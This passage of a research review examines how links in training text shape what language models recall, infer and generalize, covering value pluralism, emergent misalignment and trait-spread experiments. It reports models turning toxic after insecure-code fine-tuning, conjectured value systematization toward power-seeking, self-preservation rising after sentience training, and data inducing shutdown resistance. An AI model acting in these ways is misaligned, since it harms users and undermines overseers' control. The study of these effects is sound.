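Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose pairs appeared together an average of at least 1,097 times for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for the smaller OLMo-1B. How early in training a relation reached this count made no difference.

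These thresholds apply to linear form, and a model can recall facts below them. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, but given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, though only 44% of the edits worked. The counts are also averages over whole relations, so a well-known musician and an obscure one get the same count.

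Merullo and colleagues' result may bear on inference, though they did not test it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* found that models could build on a fact if a linear classifier could identify it from their internal states. If co-occurrence makes facts identifiable in this way, then repeating a fact could make it usable in new inferences, regardless of how many other facts it is linked to. However, the two papers define linearity differently, and neither tests whether repeating a fact enables models to draw new inferences from it.

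Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMI*, adjusted co-occurrence for how widely each entity appears. Their measure, which *Beyond Scaling* also uses, starts from

I = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))],

where P(s) is the share of training documents that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the answer, and P(s, o) the share that mention both. Suppose that, out of a million documents, 1,000 mention Orbis, 10,000 mention Oslo and 100 mention both. The two names appear together ten times as often as they would by chance, and with base-2 logarithms I is about 0.00033. If 5,000 documents mentioned Orbis and still only 100 mentioned both, the names would appear together only twice as often as by chance, and I would fall to 0.0001. The final score takes the logarithm of I, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and lowers it for smaller models.

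The researchers compared this score with the accuracy of 24 models on 12,671 facts, asking about each fact in 20 wordings. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, co-occurrence alone accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy, and the adjusted score accounted for 86%. But they calculated these percentages from the average accuracy of groups of facts with similar scores, which removes most of the differences between individual facts. For single facts, predictions from the adjusted score were typically off by about 27 percentage points, compared with about 30 for predictions from co-occurrence alone. The score predicts how much a model knows overall much better than which facts it knows.

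The adjustment also suggests that more links don't always help. A company with many connections appears in many documents that don't mention where it is based. Jiang and colleagues expect a model to have more trouble recalling Apple's headquarters than Nvidia's, because text uses the name "Apple" in so many contexts. Extra links could make a fact about a company harder to recall if they add mentions of the company but not of that fact.

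### Variety of contexts

*Facts in Stats* reports an experiment on variety in which small models were trained on 100 invented facts. Each fact was a pair of arbitrary tokens, placed inside sequences generated from ten templates. The templates differed in their surrounding tokens, in the fact's position, or in both. Every fact appeared about equally often, but some models were trained with each fact in only one template and others with each fact in as many as nine. The experiment then tested whether the models could recall a fact in a template where it had never appeared.

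When the templates put facts in different positions, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates recalled it almost perfectly in those templates but failed in new ones, and more training didn't help. When facts always occupied the same positions, seeing each fact in few templates delayed learning slightly.

Models took longer to learn the facts when variety was high. After about 3,000 training steps, a moderate amount of variety gave the best recall in new templates, but by 16,000 steps the models with high variety had caught up. Too much variety might therefore make it harder for a model to learn a fact that appears only a few times in ordinary text, though the experiment used tiny models and did not test facts of different frequencies together.

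The facts in *Facts in Stats* had no links to one another, so variety can matter even without connections. Variety and connections are hard to separate in ordinary text and in the fine-tuning experiments with varied documents. However, the study tested recall, since the training text stated every fact the models had to produce.

### An early test of inference during pretraining

Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, tested inference more directly. They trained a BERT model from scratch on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and saved copies of it along the way. At 20 stages of training, they inserted statements such as "A bird can fly" into a batch of ordinary text and updated the model once. They then checked whether it had become more likely to complete "A robin can" with "fly". The measure was

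log p(conclusion after the update) − log p(conclusion before it).

For comparison, they measured the same change for a completion that the new statement did not support, such as a property of fish.

If pretraining taught the model to draw such conclusions, the supported completion should have gained more than the unsupported one, and its advantage should have grown during training. By the end of training, it gained no more. Throughout the second half of training, learning that birds can fly raised the probability the model assigned to a robin being a fish more than the probability it assigned to a robin being a bird. Porada and colleagues conclude that BERT acquired its everyday knowledge from patterns of co-occurrence, without systematic inference.

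The result may understate what the model could do. BERT already assigned a higher probability to the correct completion than to the unsupported one, which left less room for improvement, and a single update is very little training. After fine-tuning to judge whether such conclusions were true, the model reached 89% accuracy on new examples, so it contained useful information about which animals belong to which class. Later experiments found that much larger models could combine some newly learned facts with older ones, so the failure doesn't hold for language models in general. The method is still useful because it compares what a model learns about a supported conclusion with what it learns about an unsupported one, which no correlation with degree can do.

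### What a sound study would need

To show that links between facts predict what a model infers, and not just what it remembers, a study would have to do the following:

- **Use unstated facts.** The model's training text must not state the tested facts in any wording.
- **Check the premises.** The model must reliably know the facts from which each conclusion follows.
- **Penalize guessing.** The test should include false statements or ask open questions, so that a habit of saying "true" doesn't help.
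- **Count frequency.** The researchers need to know how often the model's own training text names each entity, states each premise, and mentions the subject and answer together.
- **Measure variety and exposure.** They also need to know how many contexts each premise appears in and whether the text uses it in combined statements, in the position that the inference requires.
- **Compare like with like.** The questions should involve the same relation, so that the difficulty of different subjects doesn't pass for an effect of links.
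- **Predict single facts.** The researchers should fix their prediction in advance and report how well it works for individual facts, not only for group averages.

No study described so far meets all these conditions. The correlational studies and related experiments each lack something essential:

| Study | What it uses as a predictor | Frequency counts from the model's own training text | Facts known to be absent from that text |
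|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | Neighbours' scores, degree | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Links pointing to the answer | No | No |
| Smith and colleagues | Works on a topic, model size | No | No |
| Merullo and colleagues | Co-occurrence | Yes | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Adjusted co-occurrence, model size | Yes | No |
| *Facts in Stats* | Variety of contexts | Yes, by design | No |
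| Porada and colleagues | A newly stated premise | No | No |

None of the 2026 studies described here uses regression to test whether measures of the graph predict success on held-out inferences. Zhang and colleagues use a similar method, but they use a graph measure to predict the loss of particular facts a model already knows.

Models trained from scratch on invented facts allow a better test. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses a graph in which the number of incoming links varies by entity but is mostly fairly close to 20. A researcher could check whether the model draws more inferences through bridges with more incoming links, but would have to hold the number of stated chains through each bridge constant, since it would otherwise tend to rise with the number of links.

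## The argument that values are less connected than facts

The inferences tested so far concern facts, such as where a company is based, and researchers can mark a model's answer right or wrong. People also ask models about values, for instance whether to tell a friend a painful truth. Queloz argues that a model has less to work from here. His argument has five steps:

1. In some subjects, truths don't merely avoid contradiction. They also support one another.
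2. In those subjects, a model could in principle recover missing truths and detect errors.
3. Truths about value often don't form a whole of this kind.
4. A model therefore has less help in getting beyond its training text on questions of value.
5. People must therefore do more of the deciding themselves.

### Consistency and support

Queloz uses "coherence" to mean that accepting one truth gives a reason to accept others. For example, anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris. This is a stronger requirement than consistency. A collection of unrelated truths is consistent, and a bad theory can be made consistent with enough patches, as when astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition added ever more circles to the planets' paths.

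To show how coherence exposes errors, Queloz imagines a detective whose witnesses have colluded. The detective believes them at first because their stories fit together. Then the stories clash with something the detective has established beyond doubt, and the detective stops trusting the witnesses on everything else too. A model could in principle reassess its sources in the same way. Queloz suggests that sources certified as reliable could be used to choose between two equally coherent accounts.

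In practice, models are poor at the second step and often fail even to reverse a fact they have learned. This weakens the contrast between facts and values. If models learn facts largely from texts that spell out the useful combinations, then weak connections among a subject's truths hinder them less than the argument suggests.

### What value pluralists hold

The third step comes from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to another. Queloz draws mainly on Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that some of these values can't be fully realized together. Liberty and equality are a standard example, as are justice and mercy. Such values can conflict within one person who cares about both, as well as between groups with different values.

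Pluralists add that many values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them and no general rule ranks them. A person may still have good reasons to put honesty before kindness on a particular occasion. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that comparing two things doesn't require a single scale.

Some conflicts between values concern a single act, as when honesty counts against a lie that would spare a friend's feelings and kindness counts in favour of it. Others arise when a person ought to do two things but can't do both. The cause may be circumstance. With current jackhammers, for example, nobody can operate one for a living and also work as a concert pianist on the side. The cause may also lie in the values themselves.

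Queloz thinks that when two values conflict, both claims may be correct, whereas when two factual beliefs conflict, at least one is wrong. A careful person who finds that two of their beliefs about geography conflict becomes less sure of both. A person whose values conflict has to choose which claim to meet and regrets not meeting the other, which may lead them to apologize or offer compensation.

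One objection is that science isn't a unified system either. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, pictures the sciences as a loose bunch of balloons. Queloz answers that in her picture all the balloons are tied to the same material world. He quotes Thomas Nagel's view that our evaluative beliefs "are not part of the attempt to describe a single world". Williams and David Wiggins similarly argued that ethics, unlike chemistry, has no deeper level for a theory to uncover.

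Queloz also argues from history that it would be surprising if our values were orderly, since they come from many traditions combined by accident. But beliefs about nature have a messy history too, and observation corrected many of them. The argument therefore works only if nothing comparable corrects beliefs about value, which a believer in moral truth may deny. Pluralists disagree about this. Sophie Grace Chappell, whom Queloz cites, holds that values can be real without forming a system.

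### How many inferences remain

Values can conflict and still support inferences. "Kindness favours this lie" and "honesty opposes it" don't contradict each other, just as a house can be close to work and far from school. Such statements also have implications for other cases. If breaking a promise always counts against an act, and Ben's plan would break one, then something counts against Ben's plan. A pluralist can't infer from such statements alone whether Ben should go ahead. Rejecting even the inference that something counts against his plan requires a more radical view, such as Jonathan Dancy's, on which a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another.

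Chang's work on hard choices shows more exactly which inferences are lost. She argues that one option can be better than another, worse, equally good or "on a par", which means that neither is better although they aren't equal. Queloz's example is a choice between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. If the consulting firm raises its offer slightly, the job becomes better than it was. If the two careers were equally good before the raise, it follows that consulting is now better than philosophy, but if they were on a par, it follows only that consulting isn't worse.

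The comparisons still constrain one another, but more loosely. In the experiment on comparing facts, Wang and colleagues' small model could infer missing ages from dozens of statements about who was older than whom, because all ages fall on one scale. Careers that are on a par do not, and even many comparisons with other jobs may not settle which of them to choose. Queloz claims only that truths about value are "at least partly" unsystematic.

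### Replies from monists and from coherence

A monist rejects the third step. For a utilitarian, only one thing matters in the end, such as satisfying people's preferences, and honesty and kindness matter for what they contribute to it. Truths about what to do would then be very well connected, because each would follow from the same principle together with facts about consequences. Queloz notes that this attracts some people who think about AI. The psychologist Joshua Greene recommends utilitarianism partly because it offers one system for weighing values, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell favours a preference-based version.

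Kantians reach a similar result from the principle that "ought" implies "can". In their view, if someone has made two promises and can keep only one, at most one of them was a real obligation.

Regret is weak evidence for pluralism. Pluralists object that regret makes no sense if there is only one value, since someone who did the only thing that mattered has nothing to regret. A monist can reply that if a doctor saves five patients and can't save a sixth, the sixth has still lost everything, even if welfare is the only value. Monists have more trouble showing that one principle gives the right verdicts, because utilitarianism has consequences that most people refuse to accept. Monism also doesn't guarantee an orderly subject. Chang argues that even different amounts of a single value may not be comparable.

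Monism would also help a language model less than it seems to. The model's training text includes writing by utilitarians, Kantians and many others, each with a fairly coherent set of views. The connections among utilitarian views, for example, would help the model predict what a utilitarian would say next, but wouldn't help it determine whether utilitarianism is true.

Another reply is open to philosophers who think that moral views are justified by how well they fit together. They can admit that people's moral beliefs are now disconnected and treat this as a problem still to be solved. On their account, people should adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree, a state known as reflective equilibrium. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose an AI that would help individuals reach it, starting from their own principles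 and values. More recently, *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* takes up the idea with a system of several language models.

Queloz, following the philosopher Nora Hämäläinen, would answer that some of the gaps may be in morality itself. If so, a program that discards conflicting statements would learn a distorted version of morality, even though discarding them is a sensible way to clean up data on geography. Reflective equilibrium also has trouble choosing between equally coherent views. Two people can each reach one and still disagree about abortion. The detective could use an established fact to rule out a coherent story, but these two people have only their firmest convictions, which may be what they disagree about.

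### Predicting values, settling them and acting on them

Much of this dispute doesn't affect a model's ability to predict what people value. "Most people in this town think it wrong to read a friend's diary" is a fact about the town, and such facts have many links to other facts. For example, a person's religion, age and other opinions all help to predict what they think about euthanasia. Conflict between values doesn't prevent such predictions, because there is no contradiction in 60% of people approving of something and 40% disapproving.

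Kaleido, a model that Queloz discusses at length, was built to represent such conflicts. Given a situation, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, it generates 100 considerations, drops the irrelevant or repetitive ones, and scores each remaining one for relevance and for whether it supports or opposes the act. Its training data came from GPT-4, which listed about 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had described. The relevance scores are therefore closer to predictions of what GPT-4 would write than of what people would think important. Queloz accepts that a better model could reliably predict people's judgements, including those of an individual user.

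Queloz denies that this would settle what the user should do. Someone who knows that every consideration favours one career can still ask whether to act on those considerations. Even someone who had resolved always to obey the model would have to decide when and how to act. Queloz admits that this would be true even if all truths about value formed a perfect system. His fifth step therefore depends less on pluralism than its wording suggests. Conflicts between values give people more to decide, but people would have to make up their own minds even without those conflicts. A decision can also be a person's own when it relies heavily on good advice.

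The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues instead that if such decisions are personal, that is a reason to prefer general advisers to ones tailored to their user. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, replies that both kinds are limited because questions of value are unsystematic.

Models already do well by some measures of moral skill. Queloz cites an experiment by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the ethics columnist of *The New York Times*. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that models show real ability at one kind of normative reasoning when they decide, for millions of users, which requests to answer and which to deflect. A pluralist can accept both findings. They show that models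 give answers people approve of, which a model can learn to do by predicting approval, but they give little evidence of how models handle questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

A model that can predict people's value judgments may not act on them. For example, it might do something that it correctly predicts people would call dishonest.

### Whether anything corrects a mistaken value

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong builds a research programme on this difference between knowing and acting. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) argues that an AI will have to extend human values to situations its training didn't cover, and that being able to work out the right extension is useless unless the AI also adopts it as its goal.

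Armstrong thinks extending values is harder than extending knowledge of the world, because we can test an empirical model against the world. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and abandon vitalism, the idea of a special life force, based on what helped them predict and control things. An AI told to avoid human suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering when it becomes awkward to apply. It has to work out what should count as suffering in the new situation, and it can't do that by observation alone. Armstrong gives the example of a game in which a boat earns the most points by spinning in circles. An AI can discover this trick by exploring the game, but it can't learn that way that the designers wanted something else.

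*Limitations of Computational Morality* raises a practical version of the problem. Developers can test a cancer-detection system and reduce its risks, but it is much less clear how they would test a chatbot that gives moral advice.

Armstrong's contrast is a little too sharp, because facts still matter to values. To extend a concern for happiness to new cases, an AI has to learn how smiles, hormones and people's reports of their own happiness are related and when they diverge, as he says himself. People can also give an AI evidence about what they want by correcting it. But this evidence exists only where someone supplies it, whereas a bridge built on bad calculations may fall down even if nobody checks them. Evidence about what people want also can't settle whether they are right to want it.

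Some of Armstrong's critics reply that human text already contains detailed information about human values. They argue that a model trained on it learns how people judge, argue and hesitate, so it should extend their values to new situations about as far as people would, and become uncertain where they would. This is also a good reply to Queloz, because it doesn't require a system of moral truths. People make moral judgements without one, and a model could learn their habits of judgement from examples. The reply gives less reason to think that the model will act on those values, especially after further training for other purposes. The critics themselves expect a model to inherit human failings, such as behaving worse when nobody is watching.

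In *Dialogue*, a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour from January 2026, the AI safety researcher known as davidad makes the bolder claim that somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. He thinks the most efficient way for a model to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent explanations. This extends Amodei's hope about the web of truth to ethics. In the interview *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad discusses with Vals his view that language models scaled up to superintelligence would probably not kill everyone.

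Alfour replies that neither people nor models have found any such concept. He says that people's moral judgement fails badly outside familiar situations, and that models give contradictory answers that depend heavily on the prompt. The two soon disagreed about abortion in the first few weeks. davidad said it has almost no moral weight, and Alfour objected that it does have moral weight for many people.

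Davidad has little evidence for his view. He says he regained his confidence by talking to the models, and that existing benchmarks are poor measures of the quality he has in mind. He also agrees that models still often deceive their users, though he compares them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in the exam. The contradictions Alfour points to don't settle the matter either, because models also contradict themselves about facts. A better test would be to ask models related moral questions in many wordings and see whether their answers become more coherent as the models improve. More coherent answers still wouldn't show that a model's moral views are correct, because a mistaken view can also be coherent.

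### When values become simpler

Coherence in values may be a danger. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, describes in *Value systematization* how an agent might come to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. A new theory has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. Ngo argues that values instead have to balance simplicity against "conservatism", meaning keeping the values and goals one already has.

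Utilitarianism is his clearest human example. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Utilitarianism gives clear answers where ordinary morality gives none, but accepting it means giving up some of those intuitions.

Ngo sums up the process as "grokking values". In the grokking experiments, held-out facts showed that the more compact method a model had learned was right. Values offer no such check. Several simple values may fit everything an AI did in training and differ widely elsewhere. Ngo lists some possibilities:

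| Values learned in training | Simpler value that might replace them |
|---|---|
| Forming emotional bonds with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, getting more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in an idealized setting |

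He regards two of his examples as helpful, presumably the last two. The warning doesn't depend on whether pluralists are right. If they are, the simpler set of values leaves out things that matter. If a monist is right, the simpler set might be an improvement, but the AI would still have different values from the ones its trainers chose.

Ngo gives reasons to expect less of this in AIs than in people. Training changes a network gradually, which tends to preserve what it has already learned, and a very large network has less need to save space than a human brain. Values can also become narrower. An AI that learned to acquire resources, and was then trained only in settings where the resource was money, might end up caring only about money.

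These are conjectures, and fine-tuning experiments can test only some of them, by checking how far a trained value spreads to other behavior. Ngo expects the change to be hard to predict or detect, partly because a new situation may trigger it. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

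## Experiments on how trained values spread

To find out how far a value spreads, researchers train a model to behave a certain way in one area and test it in others. If connections in the training text affect the spread of values, as they may for facts, the behavior should spread mainly to areas that the text connects with the first. Text can connect two areas by describing the same sort of person as behaving that way in both, giving one reason for the behavior in both, or often mentioning the areas together.

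### Statements that contradict the examples

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, asked what a model does when its training data shows one pattern of conduct and states an exception to it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on short exchanges in which an assistant gave advice about objects, such as a broken chair, but refused to give any about body parts, such as an infected ear. They also added statements, in many wordings, that the assistant should answer questions about certain other body parts. The data contained no examples about those. (To keep the test balanced, other statements told the model to refuse, and some concerned objects.)

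After training on the examples alone, the model gave the opening word "Sure" a median probability of 1% when the question was about a body part. Adding the statements shifted the log-odds of "Sure" over "Sorry" by an average of 0.58 in the direction consistent with the statements (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). A shift of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises a 1% probability to slightly less than 2%. (Meinke and Evans give 3%, which would require a shift of about 1.1.) The statements had an effect, but the examples still determined how the model behaved.

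Meinke and Evans used a second task to compare model sizes. The models learned to write profiles of teachers, most of them men in European countries and women in African ones, or the reverse. The models then saw statements that a country missing from the examples broke the pattern, for instance that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. Meinke and Evans tested the models on that country and on its capital, which required the further step of linking the capital to its country.

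| Model | Shift in log-odds for the country | Shift for its capital |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 0.35 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 0.46 |

If a model started at 20%, a shift of 0.52 would take it to about 30%, and a shift of 1.46 to about 52%. Word matching can't account for all of this, because the largest GPT-3 model still shifted by 0.35 when the statements used "men" and "women" and the test used "Male" and "Female". The effect on capitals shows an influence passing along a link the models had already learned, and losing between a third and three-quarters of its strength.

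### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a much more dramatic spread, this time from examples alone (recounted in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned models on answers in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws, and the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

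Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, training on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational, and neither produced the effect. The second control is more informative. Insecure code written for a class can be identical to insecure code slipped to an unsuspecting user, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The two cases differ in what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

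*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in models with more than 200 billion parameters but not in those with fewer than 70 billion. Other teams have produced it in models with 7 to 32 billion, mostly with bad advice instead of bad code, so the effect doesn't strictly require a large model.

Harmless habits can spread too. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training on outdated bird names made a model respond like someone living in the nineteenth century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeated a companion experiment with Qwen3-14B. The training data only paired numbers with place names such as "Danzig" (now Gdańsk) and contained no nationalist text. After training, the model expressed German nationalism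 unprompted and brought up the imperial and Nazi periods.

The name of a bird implies nothing about politics or technology, so these models weren't drawing a logical consequence. If links explain the result, they must be associations. Old bird names appear in old books, which also contain old opinions. The number of links may therefore matter less than what they connect to. An obsolete bird name probably occurs in few documents, but if nearly all of them date from the same period, the name is a strong clue to that period. This is still a guess, because no one has reported counting how often the names occur with the ideas that the models picked up.

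### Sports teams and politics

Before running the experiment in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) predicted that a model trained to like coastal teams would become more liberal and that one trained to like Southern teams would become more conservative. Terry expected this because Americans commonly associate the coasts with liberal views and the South with conservative ones.

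Each example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, answered with a team's name. The coastal set had 98 examples and the Southern set 99. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set, then asked both copies and the original model to answer nine questions, fixed in advance, with a number from 0 to 9. Some questions were about how much the model supported abortion, immigration or the Republican Party.

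The prediction failed. Both trained models moved away from the original, sometimes by several points, but mostly in the same direction. Both expressed more support for gun rights than the original did, usually a conservative position, and both also expressed support for abortion, usually a liberal one. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while both trained models occasionally answered 1. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a 1, one reply defended the answer, another said it had meant 9, and a third called marriage equality a basic human right.

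Terry offers two explanations unrelated to sport. The models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having, or they may have become less coherent and given more scattered answers. A third set of teams from across the country would have helped test both explanations.

The design also gave the association little chance to have a visible effect. Every example in a set asked the same question and gave a different answer, but no real fan has 99 favourite teams, so a model could learn to name a Southern team at random without adopting any Southerner's outlook. On gay marriage, the coastal model could not become more liberal because the original already gave the maximum score. Terry also assumed the link between teams and politics from general knowledge of American regions, without checking how strongly the training text connects Clemson football with conservative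 views. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that an association will carry a value with it just because people recognize it, but it is weak evidence about whether a strong, measured association would.

### Speakers, features and reasons

Researchers disagree about why a trained habit spreads from one area to another. One explanation is that pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of writer and character, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to answer as the kind that would have produced the training examples. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic call their version the persona selection model. It easily explains the result with old bird names, since a writer who uses them probably lived long ago, and it also explains why insecure code was harmless when it had an educational purpose. On this account, a value with few links in the training text should usually stay where it was trained,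 because it doesn't suggest a particular kind of writer. The exception is a value that is rare but highly distinctive, like an obsolete name.

Another explanation is that a single feature, a direction in the model's internal states, corresponds to misbehaviour of every kind. Any harmful training data would strengthen this feature, which would then affect unrelated answers. The particular value's links in the training data would hardly matter. An obscure kind of misconduct would spread as widely as a notorious one if training on it strengthened the feature, and a value that didn't affect the feature wouldn't spread at all. This account doesn't obviously explain the results for bird names, which aren't harmful.

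On the third account, a value spreads through the reasons given for it. A model that refuses to flatter one user because flattery misleads people should also refuse to mislead people in other ways. A value would not spread if the text gave no reason for it, or a reason that covered only one case, but a developer could make it spread by supplying a broader reason. This account is the closest of the three to what Queloz means by truths that support one another.

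The accounts overlap because a person's reasons are part of what makes them a certain type of person. For example, the educational control changed both the apparent speaker and the reason for the code.

### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the first two accounts. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. Before fine-tuning a model, they averaged its internal states over the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far its state for each question was from that average. They then fine-tuned the model on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and had GPT-5.4 score how evil its answers were.

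Answers tended to be more evil when the question was closer to the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, against −0.07 for models without the harmful training. Distance thus predicted well an effect that researchers had treated as a surprise, but the correlation is strong partly because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 questions, not single questions, and uses the layer that gave the best result. GPT-5.4's scores also agreed only moderately with those of human readers (0.60).

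Two further results are evidence against a single general feature. In one model, the misalignment directions produced by medical and financial advice were very similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it behave worse. The effect also depended on the form of the data. Rewriting a data set from advice into code, or from code into advice, weakened the effect by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same.

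The argument against the speaker account is weaker. When the original model was prompted to play an evil character, its answers did not depend on how far the questions were from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch the model to a new persona. But an instruction to be evil applies to whatever the user asks next, whereas a character learned from medical questions might appear mostly in conversations that resemble them. The difference between the prompted and fine-tuned models therefore doesn't rule out the speaker account altogether.

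The distance between subjects inside a model might reflect links in its training text, as it did for invented entities with neighbours in common. Subjects that writers discuss together may end up close to one another. Li, Dai and colleagues did not compare the distances they measured with the training text, so this remains a possibility.

### A shared line between two areas

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a regular relation between how strongly a model learns a habit and how far it carries it. They fine-tuned five models from four families to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, and counted such answers there and on other subjects. The two rates followed

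Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 31% of the time, and one that gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would reach about 61%.

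Models from different families fell on roughly the same line for a given pair, with R² of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main comparison. Predictions were less accurate for models left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved a model along the line, so a developer could reduce the spread only by weakening the habit everywhere.

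Models from different companies learn from much the same web pages, so we would expect them to share this pattern if the spread depended on links in the text. We would also expect it if medical and do-it-yourself questions were simply alike. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure links or similarity, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Their results do show that the spread depends on the habit as well as the pair of subjects. Sycophancy appeared about as often on new subjects as on the trained one, perhaps because flattery takes much the same form whatever the subject.

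The spread of unsafe advice also depended on which layers training could change. The slope β for spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when training could change only the first three layers and 0.37 when it could change only the last three. Feng and colleagues found a similar dependence on layers when they taught a model new facts.

### Twenty-four traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing links between values. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, honesty, power-seeking and several ethical outlooks, and fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time. After each run they measured all the other traits, which shifted on average about a quarter as much as the trained one. They then asked what could have predicted these shifts.

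| Predictor of how much trait B changes after training on trait A | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| A prompt telling the same model to show trait A | 0.58 |
| The average change in B after training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, best version | 0.35 |
| Training on nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlation between A and B in people | 0.32 |
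| The change in A after training on B | 0.18 |

If a model learns from text which traits go together in people, correlations between traits in humans should predict how trained traits spread. They did so only weakly, although the figure rose to 0.41 for the pairs most closely related in humans. These correlations are also an indirect measure of how text links traits. Claude Opus 5.5 supplied them from its knowledge of psychology, and they describe how people score on personality tests, not what writers say about people. Novels, for example, may connect ambition with cruelty much more reliably than life does.

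Some of the spread was contrary to what psychology would suggest. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training on virtue ethics made them more spiteful, and training them to claim sentience strongly increased their self-preservation.

The third row of the table matters most for interpreting the other experiments. Each model's traits shifted in a characteristic way whatever it was trained on, and this drift predicted the results far better than human psychology did. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, drifted back towards its state before assistant training. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning may undo part of that training. If so, Terry's two models could have moved together for the same reason, and some of what looks like a new value spreading may be an older value weakening.

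The last row is evidence against a simple model in which linked traits influence each other equally in both directions. The effect of trait A on trait B was a poor predictor of the effect of B on A. The two effects were much more closely related (0.56) when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of examples, so the asymmetry may come more from the training method than from the traits. Hunter and colleagues judge that the persona selection model is directionally correct but leaves much unexplained.

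### Side effects that readers don't see coming

People can't reliably predict from reading training data how it will change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built an automated search for data sets that look ordinary but have such effects, and collected 6,575 of them, covering eight kinds of behaviour such as resisting shutdown. When they showed 64 data sets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to pick a behaviour that the data caused, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%.

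The search favoured surprising cases, so these figures don't describe typical fine-tuning data. The model's success still shows that many of the data sets contained readable clues that people missed. These clues might be links in the ordinary sense or traces of style.

In work on subliminal learning, a model picked up another model's traits, such as a liking for a particular animal, from sequences of numbers that the other model had written. No ordinary text connects those numbers with that animal, so a map of the training text would not show how at least some traits spread.

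### Adding explanations

Researchers can write new links instead of looking for ones that a model already has. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with preferences about cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their examples expressed simple tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have that taste because cream cheese is cheap or American, or for no reason.

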